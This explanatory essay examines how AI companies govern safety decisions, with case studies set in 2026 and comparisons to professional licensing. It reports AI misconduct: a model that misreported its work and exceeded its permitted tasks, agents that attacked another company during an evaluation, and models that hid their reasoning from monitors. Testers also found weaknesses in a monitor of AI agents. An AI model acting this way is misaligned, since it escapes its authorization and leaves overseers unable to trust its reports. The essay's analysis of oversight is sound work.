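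The members that Google names or describes are executives and directors. The latest version of the rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April and adds a section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

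### Which of these could hold up a release

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Staff; the Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Staff |
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the assessments | Responsibility and Safety Council, among others |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or his designate | Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; since 2026 the board and Trust must also approve marginal-risk cases | Launch Review forum |
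| Who supervises? | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board, part of which the Trust elects | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors |
| Who picks the advisers or deciders? | Executives pick the advisers | The company picks the officer | The company |

Google DeepMind's forum and the approval that Anthropic needs in marginal-risk cases come closest to reserved decisions, because a release cannot properly go ahead without approval. They differ from a Qualified Person's certificate in Europe because the companies created both requirements and can abolish them, and because neither requires the decision-maker to hold a qualification that an outside body controls.

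None of the internal positions is protected. Anthropic has a policy, expanded in February 2026, against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety rules. But a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed every rule has no breach to report. The directors and trustees are more secure because they don't depend on the executives for a salary, but they see much less of the testing.

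### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's staff had a success in September 2026, just after the company released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra in August. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI itself decided what the requirements were and when it had met them.

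A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. It gave up on hard tasks less often than the earlier model, but internal tests found more deceptive behavior. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says it also tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

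On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done.

To OpenAI's credit, the testers found a serious problem, the company's leaders heard about it, and the model stayed off the market. At Morton Thiokol, by contrast, the managers heard the engineers' warning and then withdrew it.

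But the case doesn't show that OpenAI's executives had to accept the judgment. Imagine two companies whose safety staff find that a new model deceives customers. The head of safety can block the release at one company but only advise against it at the other. If neither chief executive wants to sell the model, both companies shelve it and issue similar statements. An outsider could tell the companies apart only if a chief executive wanted to release a model and the head of safety still said no. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI's chief executive go ahead in that situation, unless the board stops him.

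OpenAI's executives had several reasons of their own to agree:

- A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product for customers who want to hand it long tasks.
- Regulators and the press were watching the company closely after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.
- The company had other things to sell. It had added two more models to its GPT-6 range the week before and said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

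The executives may have agreed simply because the tests worried them. But advice that executives find persuasive needs no protection. A harder case would be one where a competitor had just overtaken OpenAI and the company had nothing else to release.

OpenAI also controlled the standard. The framework lists following instructions among the things that can show a model is safe, but it sets no figure for how often a model may go beyond its instructions. Jain called it a trade-off. Without a published figure, outsiders couldn't easily tell if OpenAI lowered the standard for the next model.

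### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its ability to make them safe fell behind. The pledge was always qualified. By 2025, the policy allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if the company could not put the required safeguards in place at once. If the risk stayed too high, the policy required the company to stop.

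Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

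A company's freedom to pause gives its staff much less leverage than a duty to pause. Suppose a researcher concludes that the safeguards on a new model are inadequate. Under the old pledge, she could point to the rule, and executives who went ahead would have had to explain why they were breaking it. Under the new policy, she can report the same conclusion, but it has no effect unless she persuades the executives, who can go ahead without overruling her.

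Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. So the people who could change the standard were largely the people it was meant to restrain. Kaplan is a distinguished scientist, so this was not simply a case of managers defeating experts. But because the standard belonged to his employer rather than to his occupation, Anthropic needed only its own board's consent to change it.

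Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. The measurements had also become less reliable. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it could no longer easily rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company will find it hard to keep a rule that can halt its main business based on such an assessment.

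Both reasons are serious, but a company that just wanted to escape a burdensome promise could have given them too. The timing fits either explanation, since a rule's defects are most visible when following it is about to require a sacrifice. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called this a precaution rather than a response to any incident, and that dozens of employees would move from developing models to security and monitoring.

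Anthropic therefore delayed training even though it had dropped its promise to do so. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, though, the company's leaders made the decision, and the policy would have let Amodei decide otherwise. Anthropic may bind itself again. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it has promised a policy framework by that date on how fast AI development should proceed.

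California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may still change or drop a rule in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Shares, computers and a small number of employers

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. An expert who recommends a delay may therefore lower the value of her own shares.

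The threat of dismissal is probably a stronger pressure than the share price. Suppose a safety researcher has been promised $3 million in shares, but will receive $2 million of that over the next three years only if she stays. A delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost her $150,000, while losing her job would cost her $2 million. Owning shares also gives her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but she can lose no more than her shares are worth, however much the disaster harms other people.

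Owning shares can also turn employees against their board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had clear legal power to do so, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A sale of employees' shares, valuing the company at $86 billion, was pending at the time. But many employees may have sincerely believed the board was wrong, and it had given them little explanation.

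A planned share offering adds pressure because a company wants good news before it sells shares, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic announced on the eve of its offering in November 2026 that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article relaying the *Financial Times*. When the newly listed company postponed its next training run, its shares rose 8%. Something else may have moved the price, but investors don't always punish a delay.

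Listing a company on a stock exchange may make its experts more independent. Once they can sell their shares, usually after a few months, less of their wealth depends on one employer. Listing also brings the company's securities lawyers under an American rule that makes them report serious violations up to the board, so a lawyer who learned that executives were misleading investors about safety tests would have to report it.

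Spending on computers is harder to avoid. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A company with such bills needs to increase its income quickly, and new models are the main way to do it. During a pause, the computers could still run older models or safety tests, but those may bring in less money than a new release.

An expert who clashes with her employer also has few other places to work. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and someone who specializes in testing them needs access to one. For now, the demand for AI researchers gives her considerable bargaining power, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. But competitors face the same commercial pressures, and no law requires them to employ anyone with her skills. Government institutes and nonprofit research groups face less of that pressure, but they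 generally pay less and depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

### Why executives keep the last word

A safety expert can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, but her expertise does not settle how much of that risk to accept in return for the model's benefits, such as helping the grid's defenders find the same flaws first. Freidson thought the same about doctors' expertise. On this view, someone with broader responsibility should make the final choice. In a company, that is normally the chief executive, whom the board can replace.

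Speed is another reason, since a committee that could block action by failing to decide might also delay an emergency shutdown. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, and its rule against filibusters lets the chief executive withdraw a model without waiting for the group's recommendation.

The companies also want to respond to competitors. OpenAI's framework permits weaker safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and that weakening its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Judging whether these conditions are met takes knowledge of the whole industry, which the staff testing one model may not have.

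Another reason to leave the executives some discretion is that the science is immature. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". An aviation inspector can compare a bracket with an approved drawing, but AI evaluators often have no agreed standard, so giving them a veto would sometimes mean enforcing one person's guess.

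These are good reasons for someone other than the evaluators to decide which risks to accept, but weaker reasons for letting executives choose the evaluators, decide how long they serve and rewrite the thresholds. Executives already run companies while depending on financial auditors they may not hire or dismiss. OpenAI's chief executive could keep his power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group even if someone else appointed its members. If he overruled them, the board would at least know that he had rejected advice from people he had not chosen.

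## What happens when AI safety staff disagree or talk to outsiders

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. They replied that they had been doing their jobs, which included talking to outside experts. The dispute is about whom they were allowed to talk to, and how. None of the three had the power to block a release.

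### Work with outside experts

Since late 2024, leading AI models have worked through hard problems in writing before they answer. Staff can read this reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang, that urged developers to preserve this ability, known as monitorability. They feared that companies would adopt new internal designs in which more of a model's reasoning is unreadable.

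In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorized him to talk to.

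Korbak worked on the investigation into July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amelia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would see too little. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that dealt with METR. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

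### The investigation and the dismissals

On September 1 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting confused, but also warned of a race toward models that nobody can monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers, says that OpenAI's own paper on Astra describes the model as harder to monitor.

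OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving *The Information* anything confidential. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

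| | The researcher's account | OpenAI's account | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The company told him he had used unsanctioned channels to talk to a third party. Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice. | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason. | What the other reasons were, and what the deleted messages contained |
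| Balesni | The company told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. His managers knew about the work. | He violated clear policies on sensitive information. | Which information, and which policy |
| Wang | The company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. It had failed to remove her access when she asked, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. | The access itself was not the problem. | What the problem was |

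The researchers wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and published the letter on October 8, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for the article in *The Information* that had undermined their efforts to agree on limits with other companies. They said OpenAI was still developing its policies on working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They asked the company to go ahead with outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable, and state clearly how staff may work with safety organizations.

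OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes, and they praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. They also said that the company was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment.

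Balesni disputes this. He wrote that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. It may have good reasons, since a description could reveal the secret it wants to protect, and employers usually say little about individual dismissals. The newsletter thezvi, which is critical of the company, grants that OpenAI faces legal and ethical obstacles to explaining more. But without that information, outsiders cannot check the company's central claim, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation either.

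Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI risk, thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. But one search for a leak can turn up different breaches by different people, so the differing reasons are weaker evidence than they seem. A leak search is also a convenient way to get rid of critics. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who used Signal or opened the wrong email.

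### Accepted practice and company rules

The researchers appeal to the customs of AI safety research, in which people work across companies and test ideas on outside experts after removing any secrets, while OpenAI appeals to its confidentiality rules. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a researcher can follow those customs and still break the rules.

The company has a serious case. A new design could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an investigator who finds that messages have disappeared can't tell whether they contained gossip or blueprints. An employee who decides that a document is safe to share is asking the company to trust his judgment about its property. Unwritten customs are also easy to stretch.

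But safety researchers have good reason to consult people elsewhere. Colleagues at one company tend to share its assumptions, and many own stock in it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* similarly describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". If a company assigns a researcher to work with outsiders and then dismisses him over how he did it, the next researcher in the job will probably tell outsiders as little as possible. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI disputes that it has given them any reason to be afraid.

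In medicine and law, the profession sets some of the rules for disagreeing with colleagues and talking to outsiders, alongside the employer. A hospital doctor who wants a second opinion from a specialist in another city follows confidentiality rules that both learned in training and that a licensing board can enforce. An American lawyer who is unsure what she may disclose can ask a bar association's ethics committee first. AI safety researchers have shared habits, but no recognized body that can turn them into rules, advise a researcher in advance, or hear both sides of a dispute afterward.

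Such a body might not have sided with the three. It might have found that Korbak should have kept to OpenAI's chat system, but other researchers would have had more reason to believe that verdict than the company's. Instead, OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. The research leaders who defended the decision are scientists but also company managers, much like the medical director who has a budget to meet. This was bureaucratic control by Freidson's test, whether or not the decision was right.

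### Evaluators inside the company

Less than three weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI had promised to give outsiders more access. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access to a company's staff and systems, close to what an employee has. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea "great" the same day.

On September 29 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it. The accord also gives no clear instructions on how to carry out the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters.

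An embedded evaluator could solve part of Korbak's problem. If the company has agreed that staff may speak freely to a certain person, they no longer have to guess whether a conversation will get them fired. But the public benefits only if the evaluator can publish what she learns. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on October 5, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, and did not claim a right to approve whole reports.

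The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, but a nervous employee is unlikely to confide in an evaluator while a colleague is watching.

Anthropic settled its terms with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what the company removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff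 to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and so far only METR has the highest. At the lowest, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute.

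Even METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Excluding architecture is awkward because it partly determines whether anyone can read a model's reasoning. Balesni's proposal and OpenAI's hunt for the leak both concerned architecture. METR can test whether a finished model's written reasoning is misleading, but under these terms it might learn about a less readable design only from its effects. Anthropic says architecture information is at high risk of leaking, which is probably true, since even a short description could help a competitor.

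Anthropic compared the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. But bank examiners work for the government and banks don't choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose their pollution auditors. METR is under a different pressure from a small audit firm. It isn't short of money, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it can't do this work without access that only the companies can give.

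OpenAI has tried a smaller version. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior, and they found several new weaknesses. METR published its account on October 22 and said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. This is a good argument for outside testing, since OpenAI's staff had evidently missed the weaknesses. But three weeks is too short to learn which employees are worried and what worries them.

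RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report of the Hugging Face investigation and removed unpublished data, though the researchers said the main conclusions survived. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

None of these evaluators can delay a release, but they can tell the public that a company went ahead against their advice if they learn of the decision and the explanation is not redacted.

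### Petitions and resignations

The demand for AI researchers also gives them some collective power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

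In the summer of 2026, employees of several developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to control the speed of AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of the leading companies' staff. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 came from OpenAI. By mid-September Amodei and Altman had both endorsed the idea of pacing.

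Staff say they also helped change OpenAI's politics. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions, and executives were also facing a political backlash, so it is uncertain how much the employees influenced these decisions. Their power is also limited, because a petition signed by a tenth of the industry carries no threat to quit like the one that brought Altman back in 2023.

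Some researchers have left and explained why. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because she feared that its plans for advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to exploit what users had confided. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that it had become hard to make sure an organization's principles guide what it does, according to Scripps News.

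In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some researchers thought their products could wipe out humanity. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Coxon has said that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked him, and both chief executives endorsed pacing shortly after he left. They may already have been leaning toward it, but the sequence suggests that a published outside report can give people inside a company more influence.

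Resigning is expensive, and a researcher can do it only once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, at a time when the law offered him little protection. A researcher who leaves also stops seeing what the company does. Similarly, the doctors in Freidson's early research who stopped sending patients to a careless colleague no longer saw how that colleague worked.

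In late November the news site Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on interviews with more than 20 people. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees said the most advanced internal models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies could fix this, and others wanted them to stop training new models. NV's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) adds that staff accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

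OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Axios article named none of the worried employees, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out, so readers can't tell how senior they were or how many colleagues agreed. Their anonymity, eight weeks after the dismissals, fits the claim that staff are afraid to speak, but it is not strong evidence, because people at secretive companies have always preferred to talk to reporters anonymously.

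### What the law protects in December 2026

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues argue that these laws leave out much of what AI researchers fear, because training a dangerous model may be legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague responsible for investigating such problems. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed.

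The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of the most serious safety incidents. A contractor or an engineer who happens to discover the same danger has to rely on more general laws.

Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, but only if they are reporting a breach of the Act. They may go straight to the authorities. National courts apply these rules, so the directive will probably help a researcher dismissed in Paris more than one dismissed in San Francisco.

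| Form of disagreement | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a manager of a catastrophic danger | Protected, for staff who handle such risks | Protected only if the danger involves a breach of the AI Act |
| Reporting a breach of the AI law to the authorities | Protected, for the same staff | Protected |
| Discussing company information with an outside evaluator | Not specifically protected | Not specifically protected |
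| Going to the press | Not protected | Protected in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to act |
| Arguing that a lawful release is unwise | Protected only if the danger is catastrophic | Not protected |
| Signing a petition for slower development | Not protected by this act | Not protected by these rules |

A separate California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and petitioning the government arguably counts as one. Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive gives researchers a clear right to refuse to work on a model, whereas American nuclear workers can refuse to take part in unlawful practices.

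The three OpenAI researchers probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, but METR and Redwood Research are not among the recipients it lists. Balesni could have taken his proposal to the attorney general instead, but he would have needed reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. A design that companies might adopt some day is hard to describe that way.

SB 53 does make a pretext for dismissal harder to defend. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The heavier burden of proof would help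 in a case like hers, but concerns about children using a chatbot would probably fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

Congress has been considering a broader protection since May 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. A researcher whose managers responded inadequately to her warning about such a danger could therefore report that failure without having to identify a legal violation. Grassley tried to hurry the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November.

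Other proposals could remove some existing protections. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. But it would also protect whistleblowers and require the largest developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that a Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

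Anthropic has privately circulated a draft of its own. Wiblin reports that it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to independent evaluation. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. If a federal law removed California's safety requirements but left its whistleblower rule in place, an employee there could still report a catastrophic danger, but not a violation of the state's safety requirements, because those would no longer exist.

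## Proposals to make AI safety judgments professionally independent

Medicine, law, auditing, drug manufacture and aviation all have rules that protect an expert's decision from the people who pay for it. These rules protect different things and have failed in different ways.

| Field | Decision protected | Legal source | Who can dismiss the expert? | Who enforces? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
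| Medicine (Oregon) | Medical judgment | State ban on corporate practice, tightened in 2025 | The practice's owners, mostly doctors; hospitals can dismiss doctors they employ | Medical boards, and practices that sue | Investors ran practices through a "friendly" doctor who owned them on paper |
| Law (United States) | How a lawyer handles a client's case | State court rules based on Model Rule 5.4 | The client or the law firm | State courts and their disciplinary bodies | An in-house lawyer's client is also her employer |
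| Auditing (American listed companies) | Whether to approve the accounts | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | A committee of independent directors | The SEC and the audit oversight body | The audited company still pays |
| Drug manufacture (EU) | Whether a batch can go on sale | Directive of 2001 | The employer, which must tell the regulator | Medicines inspectors | Outsiders can't see who refuses or what happens to them |
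| Aviation (Boeing) | Whether a design or aircraft complies | Federal law on delegation, tightened in 2020 | Boeing | The FAA | Managers pressed unit members to approve aircraft |

Each field has a defined decision and an enforcer outside the employer. The rules do much less about pay and dismissal, where most of the failures started. Proposals for AI raise the same questions: which decision the proposal would protect and by what law, who could still remove the expert, and who would stop a company that ignored her.

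### Licensing the engineers

The most complete proposal comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her opening example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease. They built, tested and introduced some within four weeks. A review of 62 models that read chest scans found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals were already using such tools on patients.

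Sharma wants Congress to create a federal licensing board that includes members of the public, and to allow only license holders to build commercial AI products. Applicants would need standardized training, including courses on safety and ethics, which few AI degrees now require. License holders would have to follow detailed technical standards. Her model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing drafts in practice and inviting public comment. The profession would discipline its own members through tribunals that could fine engineers or take away their licenses, and people harmed by engineers' work could sue them for malpractice.

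Sharma argues that malpractice law would protect engineers as well as expose them to liability. Courts would compare an engineer's decision with the accepted practice of her profession, so a jury could not simply substitute its own opinion. An engineer could also tell her manager that following an order would be malpractice and might make the company liable too. For instance, if the profession banned releasing highly capable models for anyone to download, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that this would let engineers dissent "without having to resign".

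Her comparison with medicine is too optimistic here. She writes that a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would compromise care. But American doctors already had licenses and malpractice law when Oregon's lawmakers decided they needed a separate bill to keep management companies from setting appointment times. The threat of a lawsuit helps most against an order that plainly breaks a standard, and less when a manager shortens the testing period by a day or two with each new model.

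Sharma also expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance. This would give companies a financial reason not to issue reckless orders, but the engineer would have little of her own money at stake. Her main reason to refuse such orders would be the risk of losing her license, and Sharma concedes that state medical boards lack the money and staff to discipline doctors properly. She suggests funding the AI board well and perhaps letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce its standards. A separate agency is probably wise because colleagues seldom punish one another, although it would move some control from the occupation to the state.

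Sharma also proposes something similar to a reserved decision, in which whoever gives final approval to an AI product would be responsible for all of it, from the choice of training data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers applied the same principle after two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer answered only for his own part of the design, but the committee held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for the whole design. Sharma's rule would stop a large company from dividing a decision among so many people that nobody is responsible for it. But if the company could replace a reluctant signer with another license holder, the signer would have little power over the decision despite bearing most of the blame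 for it.

The license might also not cover important safety judgments. Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities because they are not building products for the public, and she would let the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a license that applied only to commercial products might not have covered anyone involved.

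Under Sharma's plan, engineers would gain power over how companies build AI products, and the board would control who may become an engineer. A simple oath would change much less. The TIME opinion article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The oath might strengthen an engineer's conscience, but it would not bind her employer.

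### A profession of AI checkers

In September 2026 BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, called on the AI industry to professionalize. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh that doctors, lawyers and architects have responsibilities beyond technical skill (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). She focused mainly on AI assurance, the work of checking whether systems are safe and do what their suppliers claim, which she called an "emerging profession". BCS leads a consortium for the British government that is meant to lay the profession's foundations. Four in five BCS members surveyed wanted recognized ethical training or certification.

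In 2024, BCS's *To prevent 'AI's Post Office', experts should be licensed* had already called for everyone in a high-stakes AI role to be licensed and listed on a public register, and for clear ways to report unethical orders. It also said large organizations should publish their policies on the ethical use of AI, so that chief executives would share the responsibility. The title refers to a scandal in which British courts used evidence from faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of people who ran post office branches.

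A voluntary register would be a form of certification, since companies could still hire people who weren't on it. BCS, or whichever body kept the register, would influence who counts as qualified but have no power over what employers do with a qualified person's advice. It would also gain members, which gives BCS an interest in the proposal.

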